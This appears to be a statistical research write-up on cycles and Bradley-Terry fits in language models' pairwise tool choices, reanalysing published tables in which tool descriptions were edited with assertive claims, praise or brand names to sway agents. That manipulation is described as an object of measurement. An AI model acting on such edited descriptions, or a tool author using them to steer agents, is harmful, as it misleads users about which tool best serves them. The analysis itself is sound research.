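Kendall and Babington Smith counted cycles in the choices of a judge who compared each pair once. An evaluator of tool choices has many trials per pair, and can count cycles either among the majority winners or within each single pass through all the pairs. Only the majority count can test weak stochastic transitivity, because the single-pass count also includes cycles that arise when choices vary randomly between trials.

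A judge can be consistent within each pass without being stable between passes, and the reverse is also possible. If a judge drew a random ranking at the start of each pass and followed it to the end, no pass would contain a cycle, but the judge would have no lasting preferences. Another judge might repeat the same cycles in every pass and produce the same final ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues found a difference between consistency and stability when they had language models set priorities among homeless households and emergency patients. Llama had the highest ζ throughout, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run.

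### How noise creates cycles

If a model has exactly a 50% chance of choosing either tool in each pair of three tools, the winner of each pair is random. Of the eight equally likely patterns of winners, six are rankings and two are cycles, so an apparent cycle turns up a quarter of the time. In this case, extra trials do not lower the rate, because one tool in each pair will usually still finish narrowly ahead.

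If a model likes ten tools equally, 30 of the 120 triads will be cyclic on average. By our calculation the standard deviation is 4.7, so counts between about 20 and 40 are common. The chance that its choices form a perfect ranking is about one in ten million. A nearly complete ranking is therefore strong evidence that the model isn't indifferent between the tools, even if a few cycles count weakly against a ranking.

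Noise also creates cycles even when a true ranking exists. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses a case in which the better item wins each comparison with the same probability p. A triad is then cyclic with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5 and 9% when p is 0.9.

The same formula applies to majorities if p is the chance that the better tool wins most of a pair's trials. Suppose ten tools have a true ranking, and a model chooses the better tool in every pair 55% of the time. With 196 independent trials per pair, the better tool wins about 92% of the pairs, so we expect about 9 cyclic triads even though the true ranking has none. With 784 trials per pair, we expect 0.3.

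Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also provide confidence intervals for ζ, using a bootstrap (a method that simulates many data sets to estimate the sampling error). The theory treats the items as random draws from a large population and becomes exact only as their number grows, and ten tools is a small number for it. An interval below 1 also doesn't establish a true cycle, because inconsistent single choices can lower ζ even when the items have a true order. In their model, ζ for a large number of items is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the better item wins a single comparison, so ζ is only 0.64 when p is 90%.

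### Testing for a true cycle

The oldest test compares d with the distribution it would have if every choice were a coin toss. For ten tools, a count well below 30 lets us reject random choice. For the dog, random choice would give a count as low as 5 with probability 0.51, so the test gives no reason to reject it. Wickelmaier (2025) warns in *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, the manual for a statistics package, that the usual chi-square approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight items, for which exact tables exist.

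This test can't rule out either a ranking or a cycle. A model with firm preferences among ten tools, including one firm cycle, would pass because its choices are far from random. The reverse approach, which declares preferences intransitive only if there are more cycles than chance would produce, is worse because, as *Testing transitivity of preferences* points out, it would classify a chooser who tossed a coin for every pair as transitive.

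A test of weak stochastic transitivity checks whether some ranking could have produced the observed shares, allowing for sampling error. The psychologist Amos Tversky introduced such a test in 1969. The documentation of *strans*, a function in Wickelmaier's package, describes an approximate version. The function looks for an order of the items in which every share is at least 50%, replaces any shares that fall short with exactly 50%, and measures how much worse the fit becomes. It measures this with a likelihood ratio, calculated as twice the difference in log-likelihood between the observed and adjusted shares.

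The standard chi-square distribution can't be used to judge how large a ratio is surprising, because the best-fitting adjusted shares sit on the edge of the permitted region, at exactly 50%. Iverson and Falmagne worked out a suitable distribution in 1985. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of the violations Tversky had reported remained significant with it.

For three tools chosen in advance, the corrected test depends only on the pair with the smallest margin, because bringing that pair back to 50% is enough to remove the cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 independent trials, the p-value is about 0.02. If one of the three margins is 52 to 48, the p-value is about 0.34, however large the other two are. Ten tools allow 240 possible cycles, so picking out the most striking one and testing it alone would produce many false alarms. Testing all the pairs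 jointly, or running new trials for that cycle, avoids this problem.

Rejecting weak transitivity shows that no single ranking agrees with all the true majorities. It also rules out an exact fit by Bradley-Terry or any other model with i.i.d. noise. The choices could still come from a mixture of rankings, as in the Condorcet example.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer to test the triangle inequalities. Their test also compares likelihoods, but its reference distribution is a weighted mix of chi-square distributions whose weights depend on which constraints are close to failing. For his main experiment, Tversky selected eight of 18 people because they had seemed prone to cycles. Each chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Six of the eight violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. Regenwetter and colleagues then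 ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 data sets failed the test, both from the same student. About that many false alarms are expected at the 5% level.

The same data show that a raw count of cycles can mean little. Regenwetter and colleagues counted cyclic triads over all 20 passes, for which coin tossing would give an average of 50. The two data sets that failed had 29 and 46, while another had 49 and satisfied every triangle inequality. A person whose true choice shares are near 50% will produce many cycles in single passes without violating the triangle inequalities.

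A statistically significant failure of this test rejects every fixed mixture of strict rankings, and therefore every random utility model without ties. It does not prove that preferences are intransitive, because the experiment forces a choice even when the chooser is indifferent. Passing the test is informative but not conclusive, because in simulations with 20 trials per pair it detected 76.6% of randomly chosen violations, and small violations are harder to detect.

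Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out another assumption, that the chooser samples a ranking from the mixture again for each choice. People remember their earlier answers and may keep one ranking for a while. A language model in a fresh session doesn't remember its earlier answers, so the assumption suits it better, but it may still use the same ranking each time a request is repeated.

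### A bootstrap test of i.i.d. noise

*Multiple latent orderings* tests strong stochastic transitivity instead. It first ranks the items by their average share against all the others. For each triad, it then measures how far the top item's share over the bottom one falls below the larger of the other two shares (top over middle and middle over bottom), counting zero if there is no shortfall. If those two shares are 70% and 60% and the top item's share over the bottom one is 55%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The strong-transitivity deficit is the average shortfall across triads.

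Sampling noise alone makes this average positive, so the experimenters needed a baseline. They fitted the curve that best predicts each pair's share from the difference between the two items' average shares, requiring only that the curve never fall and pass through 50% at zero. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the fitted shares, using the original numbers of trials. If the real deficit exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, one utility with i.i.d. noise is unlikely to explain it.

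Seven language models chose between jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, and nearly all of the data sets failed the test. The excess remained when the experimenters analysed each prompt wording and each presentation order separately, so position is an unlikely cause.

Such a failure is evidence against Bradley-Terry, but it can occur without a cycle. It also does not rule out the broader class of random utility models, which includes the mixtures of rankings that the paper later proposes. The baseline has weaknesses too, because it uses average shares in place of utilities, which works best when the utilities are close together, and simulates every trial as independent.

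With enough trials, the test also detects departures too small to matter. In the separate analyses, the typical excess deficit was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Both were statistically significant. A Bradley-Terry model could be off by 0.02 points on the city populations and still predict almost every choice share well.

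## Do published comparisons of tools contain cycles?

Published comparisons of tools show no cycles so far, but only one study comes close to a round robin. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten descriptions of the same tool, two at a time. It covers 17 language models, up from ten in its preprint, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. We checked five of the preprint's tables for cycles and found none.

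### One tool, ten descriptions

The test cases come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. In its simplest cases, the model gets one request and the one tool that can answer it. Faghih and colleagues added a second tool with the same interface but a different description, and ran every case with the tools in both orders.

They first tested many edits against the original description. Then they took the most effective edit from each of eight categories:

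- assertive claims
- a claim that the tool is actively maintained
- a usage example
- the name of a well-known company
- numbers
- a change of length
- a change of tone
- text in other languages

The original description and a combination of several edits bring the total to ten descriptions, which form 45 pairs. Each pair is tested on 658 requests in two orders, for 1,316 test cases. A full round robin therefore takes 59,220 test cases per model.

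The two tools in a case have the same parameters, so the parameters don't suggest that only one tool will accept the model's input. They did suggest this when Li and colleagues renamed a field `recipient_id`. But this round robin compares ten ways to write a description, each applied to hundreds of functions, rather than ten products that differ in provider, name and parameters at once.

Faghih and colleagues report each tool's "correct usage rate", the fraction of test cases in which the model calls that tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. This rate also differs from a choice share because the two rates for a pair need not add up to 100%. A case counts for neither tool if the model calls nothing or gets the arguments wrong, and for both if the model calls both correctly.

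Cases where a model calls both tools don't affect which one wins, because they add equally to both usage rates. If a model correctly uses only A in 50% of cases, only B in 20%, and both in 25%, the usage rates are 75% and 45%, and the gap is 30 points with or without the shared cases. Calls with wrong arguments are a bigger concern. For instance, a usage example might help a model fill in a tool's fields correctly, which would raise the tool's rate even if the model chose it no more often.

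As a check, the preprint tested GPT-4.1 with two identical tools. The model correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. If it rarely called both, the first tool got about 86% of the correct uses, almost exactly the share that Wang later measured for GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The preference for the first tool evidently persisted in newer OpenAI models. The round robin balances this effect by running each pair in both orders.

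### The count

For each pair, we treated the description with the higher correct usage rate as the winner and counted how many of the 120 triads were cyclic.

| Table | Cyclic triads | Exact ties |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B and ToolACE-2-8B are small open models, and ToolACE-2-8B was trained specifically to call tools. o4-mini is an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The tables contain no cyclic triads, whereas random choice would produce about 30 in each. The observed rates therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, although they violate the strong version.

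In the ten-model average, the combined edit ranks first and assertive claims rank second, losing narrowly to the combined edit and beating every other single edit. Faghih and colleagues also found that these two edits were the most effective across all 17 models, including larger models and reasoning models.

Repeating the experiment with new requests could change some places in these rankings. If order affects GPT-4.1 as strongly as it did with identical tools, we estimate a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the gap between two descriptions' usage rates. For a model that ignores order, the margin could reach 7 points, because the model might choose the same tool in both trials of a request. Qwen's exact tie and the combined edit's narrow lead over the assertive one are the results most obviously in doubt.

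Even so, a reversed result doesn't necessarily create a cycle. The narrow result at the top of the average could be reversed without changing the count, because swapping first and second place in a perfect ranking gives another perfect ranking. Qwen's tie could hide a cycle only if some third description beats one of the tied pair and loses to the other.

A real cycle in the pooled rates would probably have shown up. If three descriptions formed a cycle, each beating the next in 55% of 1,316 independent trials, the cycle would appear in the table more than 99% of the time. With a 52% win rate, it would still appear about 80% of the time.

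However, the 120 triads are much weaker evidence than 120 independent tests. Each pair belongs to eight triads, so one strong preference can keep all eight free of cycles. The four single-model tables also use the same requests and the same ten descriptions, and they overlap with the average. Ten other descriptions might give a different count.

### Cycles inside a single request

Each usage rate pools 658 requests, and pooling can hide almost any number of cycles. In the invented example below, the model's choices form a cycle on 90% of requests, half in one direction and half in the other.

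| Type of request | Fraction of requests | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 45% | always | always | never |
| B beats A, C beats B, A beats C | 45% | never | never | always |
| Ranking A, B, C | 10% | always | always | always |
| All requests together | 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The pooled shares give a transitive ranking with A at the top, although only one request in ten produces that ranking. Real choices are unlikely to cancel out so exactly. But even if all the cycles ran in the same direction and every other request followed the ranking A, B, C, the pooled results would show no cycle until cyclic requests made up half the total.

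One trial in each order isn't enough to find cycles of this kind. If a model picks whichever tool comes first both times, the two trials for that request split one to one and the pair has no winner. An experimenter would need to pick a few requests and sample each one many times for every pair. A developer who wants to know how often agents will use a tool overall may need only the pooled ranking, but that ranking is much weaker evidence of whether a model orders the tools consistently each time it chooses.

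Averaging over models causes a similar problem. Even if each of three models made choices that fit a ranking perfectly, their average could contain a cycle, as in the Condorcet mixture. Cycles in single models could also cancel out. Models seem to differ in what they respond to. Wang added different kinds of praise to a tool's description and measured how much each one raised the tool's share. An appeal to popularity raised it by 18 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 16 for GPT-5.4-mini, while an appeal to experts raised it by 7 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 24 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini did only three of the eleven kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. The single-model tables are therefore better evidence than the average, but the count includes only four of them.

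### Why close contests produce more cycles

The ten descriptions differ greatly in how often they lead a model to choose a tool, which makes cycles unlikely. According to Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the originals. If the model calls only one tool each time, a ten-to-one ratio means it chooses the edited tool 91% of the time. With gaps that large, a cycle would require something unusual in a particular pair to reverse the winner.

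One of the two ways close contests produce cycles is sampling error. If the better description in every pair had only a 52% chance of winning each trial, sampling error would create about 8 cyclic triads on average, even with 1,316 independent trials per pair.

The other is that something specific to a pair may affect the choice, and more trials won't remove that effect. For example, two descriptions might use the same phrase, leading the model to choose between them on a detail it would otherwise ignore. Suppose each tool has a utility, and the log-odds for each pair equal the difference in utilities plus a fixed deviation specific to that pair. If the deviation is larger than the difference and has the opposite sign, the model chooses the tool with the lower utility more often.

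The next table shows how often this produces a cycle among three tools with evenly spaced utilities, assuming that the deviations are independent and normally distributed and that there are enough trials to remove sampling error.

| Gap between neighbouring utilities, in standard deviations of the pair effect | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.05% |

Only the gaps between the tools change from row to row. The pair effects stay the same size, so a Bradley-Terry model would be wrong about the log-odds by the same typical amount in every row. Finding no cycles among ten very unequal descriptions therefore doesn't show that the pair effects are small. The same language model might produce many cycles among ten plain, similar descriptions. Real tools that do the same job often have such descriptions, as the email tools in the public registries do.

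Language models that judge texts do produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each competitor's answers with those of one baseline model. They found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the competitors' ranking depended on the choice of baseline. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models judging long answers to questions violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% to 15.3%. If these are fractions of triads, a judge with a true ranking would produce the lower rate if it picked the better answer in 95% of comparisons, and the higher rate if it did so in 81%. The difference from the zero for tools is probably smaller than it looks, because a judge's cycle involves a few particular answers, while the tool tables pool hundreds of requests.

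### Distinct tools and newer models

No one seems to have published a round robin of distinct tools, or one of any tools with 2026 models. Blankenstein and colleagues used distinct tools, but their main experiments offered them in lists of five, which don't give a separate result for each pair. The PrefGraph benchmark tests consistency, but it mixes pairs with triples.

Wang tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on pairs of tools in both orders. But the main experiments can't reveal a cycle, because they compare each kind of praise only with a listing that has none. This gives one number for each kind, such as 31 points for superlatives and 18 for popularity with GPT-5.4-nano, and any list of numbers can be put in order. A cycle could appear only if the kinds of praise were also tested against each other, for example a listing with superlatives against one that claims popularity.

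Wang's results do suggest where to look for a cycle. Praise seemed to lead GPT-5.4-nano to pick a tool with too small a limit more often when the shortfall was modest. For a web search that needed 15 sources, the model chose between a tool that returned 5 results and one that returned 20. Four kinds of praise raised the 5-result tool's share from 8% to 68%, whereas the weaker email tool, whose limit fell much further short, reached only 20%. Wang points out that six applications with numeric limits are too few to establish the cause, and some of the other applications also required the model to convert units.

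Suppose an experimenter wrote five search tools that return 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 results, praised each one a little more than the one before, and asked a model to find as many sources as possible. Given two neighbouring tools, the model might pick the one with more praise because the difference in results is small. Given the first and the last, it might pick the first because it returns five times as many results. Those choices would form a cycle. Tversky designed his 1969 gambles the same way, with small differences in the chance of winning between neighbours and a clear difference between the extremes.

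The cycle would appear only if the model gave small differences less than their proportional weight. If each extra result and each bit of praise added a fixed amount to a tool's utility, the choices would form a ranking regardless of how much each added. The tools at the extremes would also need to differ widely in their number of results, because praise can outweigh a twofold difference. In one of Wang's exploratory tests, the request called for broad coverage, and models chose between a heavily promoted tool with 5 results and a plain one with 10. GPT-5.4-mini picked the promoted tool in every trial and DeepSeek-V3 in 98% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 28%.

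## How is a Bradley-Terry model fitted to tool choices, and does it fit?

A table of pairwise choices without cycles gives an order of the tools, but a Bradley-Terry model must also predict how often each tool is chosen over each other tool. For ten tools, it must predict 45 choice shares from ten scores, one per tool. The o4-mini results in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* contain no cycle, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model's predictions for one description's shares are off by an average of 16 percentage points.

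### The model

Each tool has a positive strength s, and the share of trials in which A wins against B is

P(A, B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A tool's latent utility is the logarithm of its strength, so the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their utilities. The formula goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the assumptions that lead to it. The simplest is that odds multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

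Equivalently, under Bradley-Terry, if a model chooses once from each pair among three tools, a cycle is equally likely in either direction.

Doubling every strength leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so a tool's strength equals its odds of beating an average tool.

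### Estimating the strengths

Let w_ij be the number of trials in which the language model picks tool i over tool j, n_ij the number of valid trials for that pair, and W_i the total number of wins for tool i. If the trials are independent, the likelihood of the data is the product, over every ordered pair of tools, of

(s_i / (s_i + s_j)) raised to the power w_ij.

The usual estimates are the strengths that make this product as large as possible. At the maximum, each tool's expected number of wins equals its observed number, which gives

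s_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)].

The strengths appear on both sides of the equation, so solving it takes several rounds. Every strength starts at 1. Each round calculates the right-hand side for each tool and uses the results as the new strengths, until they barely change. Newman describes a variant that needed about 12 rounds instead of 1,270 on simulated contests between 1,000 players, but either version is fast enough for ten tools.

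The only results the formula uses are each tool's total wins. Suppose that in three trials the language model picked A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing all three picks would still leave each tool with one win, so the estimates would not change. An evaluator therefore can't detect cycles from the fitted strengths and has to look for them separately.

If every pair of tools has the same number of trials, the fitted ranking is the ranking by total wins. Of any two tools, the stronger has a higher expected share of wins against every third tool and is expected to win more than half its trials against the weaker one, so its expected total is higher. Fitting makes each tool's expected total equal its observed total, so the observed totals give the same order. Unlike a count of wins, the model also estimates how far apart the tools are in strength, which gives a prediction for each pair.

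### When the estimates run to infinity

If a tool wins every trial, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated strength grows, so no finite estimate exists. Ford showed in 1957 that, in general, the estimates are finite unless the tools can be divided into two groups such that one group won every trial between them (as explained in Butler and Whelan, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, 2000). The condition stays the same under other ways of fixing the scale (*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, 2022).

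With o4-mini, the description with assertive claims has a usage rate of 87.2% against the original's 0.0%, and o4-mini never chooses the description with a numerical claim over the assertive one. The Bradley-Terry estimates are still finite because o4-mini sometimes chooses the combined edit over the assertive description, and the original over the combined edit.

Failure of Ford's condition is called separation. Software often does not report it clearly, but a typical symptom is a large estimate with an enormous standard error. For example, CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a package for the statistics language R, shows an estimate of 36.7 for one lizard's fighting ability, with a standard error of about 39 million.

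Separation is most likely when there are few trials, or when the evaluator records only the winner of each pair. In *Who can we trust?*, a study of language models that judge texts, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the winner-only version "hard" Bradley-Terry. They argue that discarding the margins can give a better ranking when a judge's probabilities contradict one another. But the hard version has no finite estimate if the winners form a perfect ranking, because the top tool has then won every comparison. It would fail on o4-mini's results, which contain no cycle.

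A penalty on extreme strengths solves the problem. Newman's version is equivalent to giving every tool one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. If A and B are the only tools and A wins all 20 trials, we calculate that this penalty lowers A's fitted share from 100% to about 97%. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes another remedy, adding a small constant to every win count. With hundreds of trials per pair and no separation, penalties of this size make little difference.

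### Position, double calls and missing calls

To allow for list order, add a position term δ to the log-odds when A comes first and subtract it when A comes second:

log-odds of A over B = u_A − u_B ± δ,

where u is a tool's utility. The evaluator then fits the two orders of each pair as separate results instead of averaging them. CRAN's guide uses the same term for home advantage in baseball, where playing at home multiplies a team's odds by 1.35.

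Separation can also affect the position term, δ. When Faghih and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B two identical tools, it correctly used the first in 76.7% of cases and the second in none, so the estimate of δ from those trials alone is infinite.

A single δ gives every tool the same advantage from being listed first. Butler and Whelan also describe a version with a separate position effect for each tool, which amounts to treating "tool A listed first" and "tool A listed second" as two competitors. For ten tools, this version has 19 free parameters instead of 10.

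Trials in which the language model calls both tools resemble ties. Dropping them restricts the Bradley-Terry model to single choices. Counting each tie as half a win for each tool is also common. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, where a language model compared research proposals in pairs. Butler and Whelan warn that half-wins violate the Bradley-Terry model's statistical assumptions, although they can work well for estimating strengths rather than probabilities. Davidson's 1970 extension gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two tools are equally strong.

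That extension seems to describe trials with no call poorly, because a model may decline both tools when neither suits the request. An evaluator who wants to keep these trials could give "no tool" its own strength, though this assumes that Luce's choice rule holds for three options.

### Three checks of fit

The fitting procedure returns strengths for almost any table of choices, including one full of cycles. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that the model's predictions cannot be trusted if the data violate its assumptions, and develops a formal test for such violations.

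The standard check is a likelihood-ratio test against a model that gives every pair its own share. The statistic is

G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected),

with the sum running over the wins of both tools in every pair. Ten tools have 45 shares and nine free strengths, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom. If Bradley-Terry is correct, G² averages about 36 and exceeds 51 only 5% of the time.

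In CRAN's guide, the model is fitted to 3,727 citations between four statistics journals. G² is 4.3 with three degrees of freedom, well below the 5% threshold of 7.8, so the test does not reject the model. However, repeated trials of one request inflate G², and with enough trials even a tiny misfit becomes statistically significant, so the typical error in percentage points is worth reporting too.

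The second check is to leave out some pairs, fit the strengths to the rest, and predict the missing shares. With ten tools, an evaluator can leave out five pairs at a time and cover all 45 in nine rounds, as long as the remaining pairs meet Ford's condition in each round. Leaving out requests instead of pairs tests whether the shares are stable, and a plain list of 45 shares would pass that test as easily as a Bradley-Terry model.

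The third check, HodgeRank, shows where the model fits poorly. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) take a number for each pair, such as the log-odds, and add these numbers around a triangle, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The total is called the triangle's curl. When the numbers are log-odds, the curl is always zero under Bradley-Terry because the utility differences cancel.

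HodgeRank then splits the log-odds into two parts. The first is the set of utility differences that best fits the log-odds by least squares. If all pairs are measured and weighted equally, each tool's utility is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of tools. The second part is the remainder, which consists of cycles among three tools. Jiang and colleagues use the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

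The circulating part can vary in (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent ways, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026). For ten tools this is 36. The likelihood-ratio test also has 36 degrees of freedom, because both numbers count the independent ways the 45 pairwise log-odds can depart from the values set by nine utility differences.

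HodgeRank has two practical weaknesses. In two of the assertive description's comparisons, one description was chosen every time, so the log-odds are infinite and would need a correction before the method could be applied to all ten descriptions. The remainder also includes sampling error, especially from shares near the extremes. Okahara and colleagues address the sampling error by estimating the circulating part with a Bayesian model that shrinks it towards zero unless the data support it.

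### A ranking that the model can't fit

Three of the descriptions that Faghih and colleagues tested on o4-mini show how badly the Bradley-Terry model can fail even when the choices contain no cycle. They are the original, a version that adds "This function is actively maintained", and the combined edit. In our own calculations, each description's share in a pair is its correct usage rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

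| Pair | Correct usage rates | Share for the first | Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined over maintained | 49.2% to 35.4% | 58.2% | 40.1% |
| Maintained over original | 83.8% to 1.7% | 98.0% | 79.9% |
| Combined over original | 45.4% to 37.8% | 54.6% | 72.7% |

The majorities form a ranking, with the combined edit first and the original last. In the first two pairs, the odds are 1.39 to 1 and 49.3 to 1. Under a Bradley-Terry model, multiplying these odds gives the combined edit a predicted share of 98.6% against the original, but its actual share is 54.6%.

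Strong transitivity requires at least 98.0%, and the observed value is more than 43 points short of that. It is also 3.6 points short of the 58.2% that moderate transitivity requires, but that gap is within sampling error.

Fitting all three pairs together spreads the error across them, so each fitted share is now wrong by 18 points. The errors must be equal in size because the fit preserves each description's total wins. If it overstates a description's wins in one pair, it must understate them by the same amount in the other.

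The fit also reverses the winner of the first pair. The maintained version loses to the combined edit head to head, but its fitted strength is higher because its two shares add up to 1.40, compared with 1.13 for the combined edit.

The curl of this triangle is 4.04. By our estimate, that is more than 12 standard errors from zero, even if the two orders of each request count as one trial. HodgeRank attributes about 36% of the squared log-odds to circulation and 64% to utilities. Both HodgeRank and the Bradley-Terry fit rank the maintained version first, but HodgeRank's utilities imply that it is chosen over the combined edit 73% of the time, compared with 60% in the Bradley-Terry fit. Okahara and colleagues explain why the two methods can differ. When the data contain circulation, maximum likelihood finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the win probabilities, and that model's utilities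 may not match the utility part of the log-odds, even in a balanced design.

We also fitted all ten descriptions, giving each pair equal weight.

| Description | Sum of shares against the other nine | Fitted strength (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive claims | 8.50 | 45 |
| Actively maintained | 6.54 | 7.7 |
| Combined edit | 5.85 | 5.0 |
| Name of a well-known company | 5.75 | 4.8 |
| Numerical claim | 3.70 | 1.7 |
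| Usage example | 3.34 | 1.4 |
| Lengthened | 2.97 | 1.1 |
| Professional tone | 2.87 | 1.1 |
| Casual tone | 2.76 | 1.0 |
| Original | 2.71 | 1 |

The fitted ranking matches the head-to-head results, except that the maintained version and the combined edit swap places. However, the model fits poorly, with a G² of roughly 3,000 against a rejection threshold of 51. Dependence between the two orders of a request could at most double G², and even half the observed value would be far above the threshold.

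Most of the misfit involves the combined edit. The fitted shares are off by about 16 points on average in its nine pairs and by about 4 points in the other 36. The model predicts that the combined edit will get a 10% share against the assertive description and 83% against the original, but the actual shares are 44% and 55%. A developer who used the fitted strengths to choose between the combined edit and the maintained version would choose wrongly if the two competed only with each other. Against the original, the maintained version is the much better choice.

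### A cycle that fits better

The preprint also includes tables for six models besides the four whose single-model results had no cycles. We counted cyclic triads in each table by the same method as before, and some of the tables contain cycles.

| Model | Cyclic triads out of 120 | Smallest gap in the clearest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 5.8 points |
| BitAgent-8B | 4, whichever way one tie falls | 0.2 points |
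| xLAM-2-8B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 1 | 4.8 points |
| watt-tool-8B | 0 or 2, depending on a tie | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | none |

BitAgent's cycles all depend on differences small enough to be noise. The cycles in xLAM-2-8B are harder to attribute to noise. In one, the maintained version beats the usage example by 5.9 points, the usage example beats the company name by 8.5, and the company name beats the maintained version by 6.0. Each gap is more than two standard errors from zero if the trials are independent. But ten single-model tables contain 1,200 triads in total, so a few cycles of this size could arise by chance. New trials of these triads would show whether the cycles are real.

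GPT-4o-mini's choices form a cycle. The original beats the combined edit with a 53% share, the combined edit beats the usage example with 58%, and the usage example beats the original with 54%. The curl of this triangle is 0.63, less than a sixth of the curl of o4-mini's triangle, which has no cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three pairs misses each share by about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 for o4-mini.

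The absence of cycles is therefore a much weaker condition than a good Bradley-Terry fit, and a cycle does not always make the fit poor. Three close contests can form a cycle and still nearly fit a model in which all three tools are equally strong. A firm ranking can be far from any Bradley-Terry model if the log-odds margin of A over C differs greatly from the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C. Jiang and colleagues show that if these margins add up exactly in every triangle of a complete table (zero curl), a single set of scores reproduces them all. The absence of cycles alone does not guarantee this.

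### What could cause the misfit

The usage rates pool results across requests and list orders, and when a model calls both tools, they count the use for each. Any of these could in principle distort o4-mini's shares.

Pooling over requests could account for nearly all of the misfit in the three descriptions. Suppose that o4-mini ranked combined first, then maintained, then original on 56% of requests, and maintained first, then original, then combined on the other 44%. If it always followed these rankings, the three pooled shares would be 56%, 100% and 56%. The actual shares were 58%, 98% and 55%, each within about 2 points of these values. Okahara and colleagues describe mixtures of this kind as a common explanation for intransitive data.

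o4-mini may avoid long descriptions on a little under half of the requests, in which case length would matter only when the other description was short. That would explain why the combined edit, which includes a lengthened description, gets 93% against the description that was only lengthened but just 55% against the short original. It would also explain why the lengthened description gets 54% against the original. This is a guess from four descriptions, and the shares near 50% could also come from list order.

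Every request appears in every pair, so the evaluator could use the raw records to check whether pooling is responsible. If it is, the combined edit should lose to the maintained version mostly on requests where it also loses to the original. Finding cycles within a request requires sampling each request repeatedly, which would also let the evaluator fit a separate model to each one.

A position effect of the same size in every pair cannot be the cause. With such an effect, a tool's share averaged over both orders still rises with its utility advantage. The combined edit beats the maintained version, so it would have the higher utility, and its share against the original would be at least the maintained version's 98%.

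Ignoring a shared position effect distorts the fit, but in the opposite direction from the o4-mini result. Suppose being listed first multiplies a tool's odds by about 20, and neighbouring tools differ by 1 in utility. Averaged over both orders, A then beats B 55% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Multiplying those odds predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, while the true average is 63%. For o4-mini, the share for the third pair was far lower than predicted.

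A position effect specific to the combined edit could produce this pattern. If o4-mini picked the combined edit whenever it came first and rejected it whenever it came second, the combined edit's share would be 50% against both other descriptions, however much stronger one of them was. Faghih and colleagues report only the averages over both orders in these tables. Separate results for each order would be enough to test this explanation, by fitting the Bradley-Terry model first with one position term for all tools and then with one for each tool.

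Double calls are an unlikely explanation for o4-mini. The usage rates for the combined edit and the original add up to 83.2%. For the combined edit's share of single calls to reach the predicted 98.6%, o4-mini would need to have called both tools in about 38% of cases. It would then have used at least one tool correctly in only about 45% of cases, compared with 87% when the assertive description competed with the original. Calls with wrong arguments can't explain the gap either. If there were no double calls and every uncounted case was a choice of the combined edit, its share would rise only to 62%.

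Double calls matter more for GPT-4.1. It used the tool whose description had a company name in 73.0% of cases and the one with a numerical claim in 66.0%, so it must have used both in at least 39%. Excluding those cases raises the company name's share from 53% to 56%, and excluding any additional double calls would raise it further.

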